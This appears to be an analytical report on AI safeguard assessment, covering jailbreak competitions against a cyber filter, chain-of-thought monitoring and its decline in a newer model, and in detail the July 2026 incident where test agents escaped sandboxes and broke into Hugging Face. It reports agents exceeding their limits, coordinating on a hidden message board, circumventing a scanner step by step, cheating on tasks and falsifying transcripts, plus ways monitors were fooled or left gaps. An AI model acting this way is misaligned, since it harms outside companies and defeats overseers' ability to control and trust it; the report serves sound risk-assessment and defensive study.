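In other tests of Fable 5's cyber filter, the results depended heavily on who was attacking. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task, but the rules kept them from heavily automating their attacks or going back a step after a block. UK AISI's specialists, working on Fable 5 itself, needed only a few hours to get answers to individual harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, though they could not reliably complete a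 long one. Those results were interim, and testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expected the filter to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable, and planned to update it quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. Residual risk therefore depends on both how long the filter holds and how soon the company notices a successful attack. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may go on using it for some time. A later section covers the statistical question of how much confidence an assessor can draw from a test in which nobody succeeded.

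### Attackers can choose another model

These tests all concern attackers who use the protected model. For society as a whole, coverage is the share of attackers who have to get past a strong filter. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so security depends largely on the weakest models attackers can reach. Suppose 30 in 100 attackers move to an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. Coverage is then 0.7, and even a perfect filter on the first model leaves 30 per cent of the inherent risk.

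This gap is hardest to close for models with public weights. The developer's classifiers and bans do not cover downloaded copies, users can retrain those copies to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall them.

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading ones. Epoch AI earlier estimated that frontier capabilities become widely available in less than a year. According to the security company F5, Epoch AI now puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its capability index. F5 says the gap has since narrowed with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights became public on 27 July. Safeguards have not kept pace. F5 ranks another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, fourth of 31 for capability but 24th for security.

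These figures measure general capability, and the lag in biology or cyberattacks could be longer or shorter. If it were also about four months, a filter on a new leading model would delay attackers' access to its capabilities by about that long. The delay is still useful if defenders act during it. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to organisations that protect widely used software so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model. But a developer overestimates its filter's coverage if it assumes the filter will indefinitely prevent attackers from getting the capability.

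### Counting only marginal risk

If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a developer may argue that it should be responsible only for its marginal risk, the risk its own model adds, rather than the absolute risk from all sources together. The safety case already measures marginal risk, because it subtracts the harm that would happen without the model. The dispute is over whether that baseline should assume competitors' unsafe models are available.

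*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six AI companies referred to this kind of comparison in their safety policies, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, contained a similar clause on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

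The argument has some merit. Strong safeguards cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, and they achieve little if every attacker uses another model instead. In the worked example, if a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards and all 100 attackers use it, expected damage is £19 million per year whether or not the first developer keeps its filter.

But that conclusion requires every attacker to know about the unsafe model and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. If 20 of the 100 attackers, with the same mix of patience as the rest, would have stayed with the first developer's model, removing its filter adds £3.6 million of damage per year, over three times the threshold. The conclusion also requires that attackers gain nothing from combining two models, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because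 models have different strengths. The developer also has to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, although it has trouble judging its own.

The argument is weaker still for accidental harms. A model that gives dangerous medical advice does more harm as more people use it, so a second unsafe model adds to the harm from the first.

Even accurate comparisons could lower standards everywhere. If each company may match the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards gives all the others a reason to follow. The decline could also be gradual. Suppose ten companies in turn each raise total risk by 5 per cent, and each considers its own increase too small to matter. Total risk ends up 63 per cent higher, although nobody approved an increase of that size.

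Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, but they tend to use a different baseline. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

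FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for AI that is closer to the transport rule. It consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company could not claim that meeting it is impossible. Governments could require it when they buy AI systems. This would put pressure on the developers of weakly protected commercial models but would not affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

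Marginal risk is a reasonable measure of what one company's filter achieves, but it does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company's marginal risk can be close to zero while the absolute risk is very high. Anthropic assessed both in June 2026. It estimated that the absolute risk from novel weapons was low, and said it did not consider a state more likely to gain access to Mythos 5's unprotected capabilities than to those of other models on the market. The second statement, about marginal risk, would still be true if every company's security were equally poor.

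## Monitoring an AI system's reasoning as the main safeguard

A misuse filter guards against people who want a model's help to do harm. An AI agent, which carries out long tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser, can also do harm that nobody asked for. To catch such harm, developers partly rely on reading the reasoning the agent writes as it works.

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the series of steps it writes out before it acts or answers. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate automated system reads those steps, usually together with the agent's actions, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or have someone investigate. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google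 DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and several other organisations.

### Why the reasoning is informative

Most leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word). If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to continue it through the text it writes. The chain of thought therefore serves as the model's working memory on hard enough tasks. People can usually understand this text because models learn language from human writing.

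Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and that reasoning can be surprisingly explicit about misconduct. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Developers train final answers to look helpful and harmless, but they often reward the reasoning only for leading to a good result, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to look innocent.

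Neither tendency guarantees that a monitor will see the important part. A model might write harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its internal activity, and some dangerous actions need little reasoning at all. Korbak and colleagues also listed four developments that could make reasoning less informative:

- More training that rewards only results could let the text drift away from readable English.
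- Training that grades the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, could make it a less faithful record.
- Training the final answers to look good could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.
- New designs could let models reason in internal numbers instead of text.

A new design doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a model that generates text differently from an ordinary transformer was about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart. This may be partly because the model still worked through long problems in successive blocks of text.

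### From an alert to a stopped action

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own training runs and tests. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

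This rule makes stopping the default when people are unsure, whereas the Therac-25 let operators press a key and carry on. One drawback is the extra computation for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of the computation being monitored. Another is that if the two half-hour periods run one after the other, an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it.

Monitoring that takes an hour to catch a problem can be too slow. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it.

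OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For outside customers, a monitor runs alongside the agent and can automatically pause or end a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. When requests from other companies' software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause them.

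Detection helps only if somebody responds in time, so the failure probability, p, must cover every step from detection to stopping the agent. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which the next section covers, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

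### Detection and false alarms

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents complete a million runs a month, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor detects 95 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it then misses one dangerous run every two months and raises about 1,000 false alarms a month.

Only about one alert in 106 is real. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the company needs about 500 hours of work a month, or roughly three full-time staff. They will spend nearly all of that time on false alarms, which could make them quicker to dismiss the next alert. Their checks are a safeguard that can also fail, as the 737 MAX pilots' responses were.

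The next table adds three assumptions, one at a time. People fail to act properly on one real alert in ten, HSE's typical figure for an operator. One dangerous run in five does its harm before anybody could respond. One dangerous run in ten happens where the monitor isn't running.

| What the assessor counts | Dangerous runs stopped a month | Dangerous runs not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Detection alone | 9.5 | 0.5 |
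| Also human error | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Also harm that happens too fast | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Also runs without monitoring | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The monitor's detection rate is 95 per cent in every row, but the harm that gets through is nearly eight times as high in the last row as in the first. Raising detection to 100 per cent would only reduce the last figure from 3.8 to about 3.5.

A company also has to rank its alerts, because a monitor can raise far more of them than people can read. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agent. The monitor rated 0.063 per cent of the runs at severity 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 3 means misconduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It rated another 13.62 per cent at level 1 or 2. At that rate, a million runs a month would produce about 136,000 minor flags.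 A monitor can therefore detect a dangerous run and still fail to prevent harm, if it rates the run as minor and nobody looks at it in time.

### Why an average can overstate protection

A detection rate of 95 per cent in a test carries over to real use only if the dangerous runs in real use are about as easy to detect as those in the test.

Suppose the monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs in which the agent's reasoning reveals its purpose, but only 20 per cent of those in which it doesn't. If the reasoning reveals the purpose in 95 per cent of the dangerous runs in a test, the monitor catches 95 per cent of them overall. If it does so in only half of the dangerous runs in real use, the monitor catches about 60 per cent. With ten dangerous runs a month, it would then miss about four a month, instead of the one every two months that the test result implies.

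The result is worse if the runs that are hardest to detect also do the most damage. If nine of the ten dangerous runs have revealing reasoning and together do a tenth of the harm, while the one with concealed reasoning does the rest, the monitor catches 91 per cent of the dangerous runs but leaves 72 per cent of the expected harm.

There are good reasons to expect this pattern. Korbak and colleagues think most of the risk might come from cases where a person or a model is trying to evade the monitor. Developers also build tests from misconduct they already know about, much of which they may have discovered because the model wrote it down. Some misconduct also looks like an honest mistake. If a model deliberately does poor safety research, its actions alone may not distinguish this from a lack of ability, so the monitor depends heavily on the model's reasoning.

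The detection rate also depends on which models serve as the agent and the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gave agents a hidden second task and asked another model to detect it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February says that the relative strength of the two models affected the monitor's accuracy. A detection rate measured on last year's agent may therefore be higher than the rate for a stronger agent, unless the monitor improves as well.

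### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a failure that checks on individual actions had not prevented. The company had given some employees access to a model designed to work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then got past the scanner in a series of steps. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The model had explained what it was doing in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read the whole record would have had that information.

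OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the entire run. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because forgetting them had contributed to the problem.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. The replay is useful evidence about known failures, but those same failures had guided the redesign. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

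### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, looked at how well monitoring works inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they escaped a sandbox or hid what they had done.

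METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June covers whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

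The companies' monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he also found that agents had wide permissions and that some cloud jobs were not monitored. The monitors would miss any dangerous activity in those jobs, however accurate they were elsewhere.

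OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Until the summer of 2026, it focused on coding agents used by employees and on the company's most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

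METR nevertheless thought the models of the time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. Unlike METR's researcher, who could plan in his head, a model has to write down any plan that takes long reasoning. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and brainstorming. This reassurance depends on models continuing to need written reasoning for hard tasks.

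### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model is doing from the information it sees. OpenAI measures it with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader compares the answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test:

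- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

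The score combines the detection rate with the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly does not flag. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses the geometric mean of these two rates, or the square root of their product, for outcome-property tests. OpenAI reports the product itself. By OpenAI's measure, the monitor in the invented example would score 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.95.

A monitor can score well and still raise too many false alarms to be workable. If the same monitor wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless runs, its score would fall only to 0.90, but the company would have 50,000 false alarms a month instead of 1,000. The score is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a monitor is good enough for a particular use.

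OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it entirely in lower case. Low controllability is reassuring because it suggests that the model might also struggle to disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study that tested 13 models on more than 13,000 such tasks. Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that the models could not reliably control their reasoning even when told to.

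### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that monitorability had decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, and so did one given both the reasoning and the actions, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use. A monitor given only the actions did better than before.

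Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short, sometimes empty, and left out evidence the monitor needed. Much, but not all, of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length. In some tests on health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
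|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, separate test (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The older GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7 per cent on the first measure. UK AISI found that controllability still falls considerably during longer reasoning, and cautioned that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen similar problems in training. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors. In OpenAI's tests, Astra sometimes evaded monitors when told to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

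The last row of the table matters most for the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning. If Astra can solve a half-hour maths problem without writing anything down, more kinds of misconduct may also be possible without written reasoning. Maths problems are an imperfect guide to misconduct, though, because sabotage usually takes many actions, and a monitor can check those actions too.

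OpenAI doesn't yet know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning through grading, and that a change in the model's design isn't responsible. The remaining causes that Korbak and colleagues warned about are indirect pressure and heavier training on results. Avoiding the most obvious mistakes may therefore not be enough to keep reasoning readable.

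### How much should depend on monitoring

The case for relying heavily on monitoring now is that developers have little else that works as well. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for understanding a model's internal activity still needed research breakthroughs. The Stack reported that after Astra's release Korbak, who has since joined OpenAI, said he was deeply worried by the decline, but that monitoring had "no good substitute now". The evidence still supports monitoring for long, complicated plans, because a model that has to write out its reasoning gives the monitor many chances to notice something.

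OpenAI calls monitoring an additional safeguard. Its primary safeguard is alignment, which means training a model so that it isn't inclined to misbehave. OpenAI released Astra despite the decline because it did better in tests of alignment than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of simulated workplace tasks, Astra tried to get round a restriction in 19 per cent of tasks, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

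But the two safeguards are less independent than this suggests, because OpenAI uses monitoring to measure alignment. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged misconduct there by reading the reasoning. Flags would have fallen by about the same amount if Astra had behaved as badly as its predecessor but the monitor's detection rate had dropped from 95 to 45 per cent. So large a drop in detection is unlikely, because the workplace tests, which were based on Astra's actions, also showed an improvement. Even so, a fall in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour when the reasoning has become less informative.

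Behavioural tests also have limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in up to 50.6 per cent of samples. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Treating monitoring as a supplement is safe only if the main safeguard is strong, which is also hard to establish.

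Much of the disagreement is about which harms require long written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the most severe harms probably do, because they involve planning and avoiding detection, but they left the question open. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that monitoring can support a robust safety case only if developers first show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. Astra's results make that harder to show. For harms that are quick or irreversible, a developer needs safeguards that take effect before the agent acts, such as limits on its permissions.

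A developer that relies on monitoring also has to decide in advance what it will do if monitorability falls. Korbak and colleagues suggested returning to an earlier version of the model if it falls during training. OpenAI says it won't accept further decline beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also studying monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. These could still work when the model writes nothing down, so the weakness that Astra exposed would affect them less.

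## Sandboxes as the main safeguard: the Hugging Face incident

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that carries out a model's actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and restricts which other systems those actions can reach. It should limit harm even if nobody is watching, unlike a monitor, which limits harm only if somebody acts on its alerts.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It is based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, and covers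 what the agents did but not OpenAI's response or planned repairs.

### A test with the other safeguards off

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests from customers, which would have flagged the test itself. The agents also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products to stay within bounds, and without the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

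No one monitored the agents' reasoning as they worked, either. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reported, citing Reuters' sources, that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms this for the July test, stating that the company's chain-of-thought monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The test required OpenAI to turn the classifiers off, but it did not require leaving out monitoring, since reading a model's reasoning does not reduce what the model can do.

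That left the sandbox as the main safeguard, backed by a conventional security tool that monitored for suspicious network activity. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal package service that had one. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown weaknesses in that service.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs came in May, during training, when agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach began leaving notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

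| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service during an ExploitGym run | Responders followed up an alert, traced it to the test and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline and began rebuilding it |
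| 7 July | | Restarted its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | | Connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack |

The 27 June alert is the most revealing entry because detection worked but the response failed. Responders correctly traced the security tool's alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a way into other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and that some of the early signals should have led to action sooner.

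The July repair closed the route that responders had found. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a different weakness to get back on the internet. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it modified the switches it suspected and assumed the machine was safe.

OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet and eight days after they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. Agents triggered it by turning back to OpenAI's own systems, not by attacking Hugging Face. The alert arrived at 12.03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17.37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. Escape detection is not independent of the sandbox if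 an escaped agent can obtain the means to interfere with it.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or software packages, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*. Other developers download and run those files, so tampering could have spread the damage much further.

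### Many sandboxes, one shared service

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the rest, but they all used the same package service, so their sandboxes were not independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86 per cent. If the sandboxes were separate, two or three agents would probably escape. With a shared service and a message board, the first agent out can tell all the others how to follow. An assessor should therefore treat the shared service as a single safeguard that 20,000 agents may each try to get past.

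Most of those demands came from a small part of the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Removing broken tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task cannot be done, would lower the demand rate without changing the sandbox. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

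Earlier sandbox failures probably raised the demand rate as well, since a model trained in a leaky sandbox can learn to look for leaks later. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the first route to the internet were open. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for probing the systems around them, and such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced this model.

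The agents' motive would have been hard to predict. Many had already found the answers to their tasks by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. An assessor who estimated the demand rate from what the agents stood to gain would have put it close to zero.

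### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. The company found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products.

The technical report describes these experiments as preliminary. It attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. The words "can drop" suggest a best case rather than an average.

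Even if the figure is right, the remaining risk depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI does not give. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction lowers each agent's chance of escape from one in 10,000 to one in a million, and the chance of at least one escape among the 20,000 agents from 86 per cent to 2 per cent. But if each agent started with a one-in-100 chance, the same reduction would leave it at one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one escape would be 86 per cent.

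The claim does show that OpenAI may have given up more protection than the test required. An agent told to leave other systems alone could still attack its assigned target, although the instruction might make it more cautious in general and so lower its score.

### Replaying the incident

In August, OpenAI said that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gave a more precise result. The company replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

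The length of the warning depends on which event counts as the escape. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents reached the internet at 00.06 UTC on 8 July and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04.38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after they reached the internet would have given 76 hours' warning. A warning of just over 30 hours fits a later starting point better, such as the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its virtual machine and got past the network controls.

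The difference matters because on the morning of 9 July agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services". An alert early on 8 July would have made that possible. An alert on the night of 9 July would have come in time for Hugging Face but too late for Modal's customer.

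Hindsight probably makes the replay's result look better too. When OpenAI reviewed old transcripts for its August report, it improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. The replay may not have used exactly the same improvements, but the people who built the expanded system knew what had happened in July. As with the earlier replay of failures by OpenAI's long-running model, the result is good evidence that OpenAI would catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of escape.

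OpenAI is still finding out whether its first detectors recognise unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they pass as harmless to the next stage of review, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

The July agents were also unusually easy to notice. More than 50 joined the message board within hours, and many wrote openly about what they were doing. If a monitor had a 5 per cent chance of catching each agent, independently of the rest, it would have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. A single agent that wrote little would give the monitor far fewer chances to catch it.

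Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising misconduct in one transcript is different from raising a useful alert while monitoring millions, and he concludes that monitoring the chain of thought offers little practical protection. The replay does not resolve this objection because it covered only one incident and does not show how many false alarms the same settings would produce across all of OpenAI's work. Diario TI adds that nobody has published an independent check of the replay's result.

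Parts of the transcripts may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, replacing the command that had run with a different one. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The agents also planned the deception openly in their reasoning, so a monitor would have had a good chance of noticing the plan.

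### The September escape

Better evidence came in September, when a model found another way out during a training run. It exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, to reach the live internet. This time the monitors were running, and they flagged the escape within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards. The Tribune reports that training stopped for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

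Unlike the replay, this was a live test on an escape that OpenAI had not used to design its monitors, and both the software and people responded. It counts against Küsters' more sweeping conclusion. But one success does not establish a detection rate, and an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in OpenAI's account unless somebody found it another way.

In August, OpenAI said it was building controls to ensure that no single compromise would give an agent access to the internet. A few weeks later, a single misconfiguration apparently gave an agent that access. It was at least the third time since May that agents had reached the internet from OpenAI's research sandboxes without permission. An assessor who still assigned those sandboxes a very low probability of failure would have to explain why another escape was less likely than the last three.

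### Whether the sandbox was badly built

OpenAI's technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It calls for several independent safeguards at each stage, to prevent an attack, detect it and limit its effects, so that security does not depend on any one sandbox, network control or supporting service. OpenAI now restricts network access separately around each sandbox and around the cluster that contains it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also presents sandboxing as one safeguard among several, alongside alignment, blocking and monitoring.

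Some outside experts fault the way OpenAI set up the test. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that the sandbox was clearly insufficient for the model, and that OpenAI should have run the test on systems completely cut off from the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy" with its evaluations. If they are right, the incident is mainly evidence against this sandbox rather than against sandboxes in general.

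Many sandboxes used the same login for the package service. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet through that service in May, yet agents could still use it in July. On 19 July, agents took control of a machine by exploiting a publicly known vulnerability. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment, so the tests may never have needed a live connection to it.

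In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped by finding weaknesses that nobody knew about, not even the service's developer. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI employee told TIME that the company always tries to repair its sandboxes after an escape but can't anticipate everything a creative AI might try. Cutting off the internet is also harder than it sounds. OpenAI had already denied the sandboxes a direct connection, but the agents escaped through an indirect one. In the formula's terms, the block on direct access may have had a low failure probability, but its coverage was incomplete.

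Relying on a sandbox alone is unsafe, even though a better one would have made the July attack much less likely. OpenAI says it had tested and validated this sandbox, so the people responsible did not know it was inadequate. Even when a sandbox is otherwise strong, most of the remaining risk can come from the chance of a serious flaw that nobody has noticed, like the disabled switch at Buncefield.

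### Test breaches at other companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cyber tests for similar cases and found some. Its models did not have to break out, because a miscommunication had left the test environment with open access to the internet, according to the blogger thezvi in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. In three cases, a model broke into a real company's systems, at first taking them for part of the test. One model realised its mistake and stopped. The other two continued, and one of them published a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times. Like the switch on Tank 912, Anthropic's sandbox was supposed to be protecting people but was doing nothing.

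Thezvi puts the number of times this happened at 141,006. If that figure counts separate runs, about one run in 47,000 ended in a break-in. This rate roughly measures the inherent risk of those tests, since they had no working sandbox. At OpenAI, 700 agents out of tens of thousands joined an attack, or at least seven in 1,000. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but the higher rate at OpenAI is what one would expect if agents that can share their discoveries are far more dangerous than agents working alone.

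Meta has reported similar incidents. SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs writes that Anthropic's and Meta's cases were all tied to testing by one contractor, the AI security company Irregular, which has begun publishing reports on what went wrong. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

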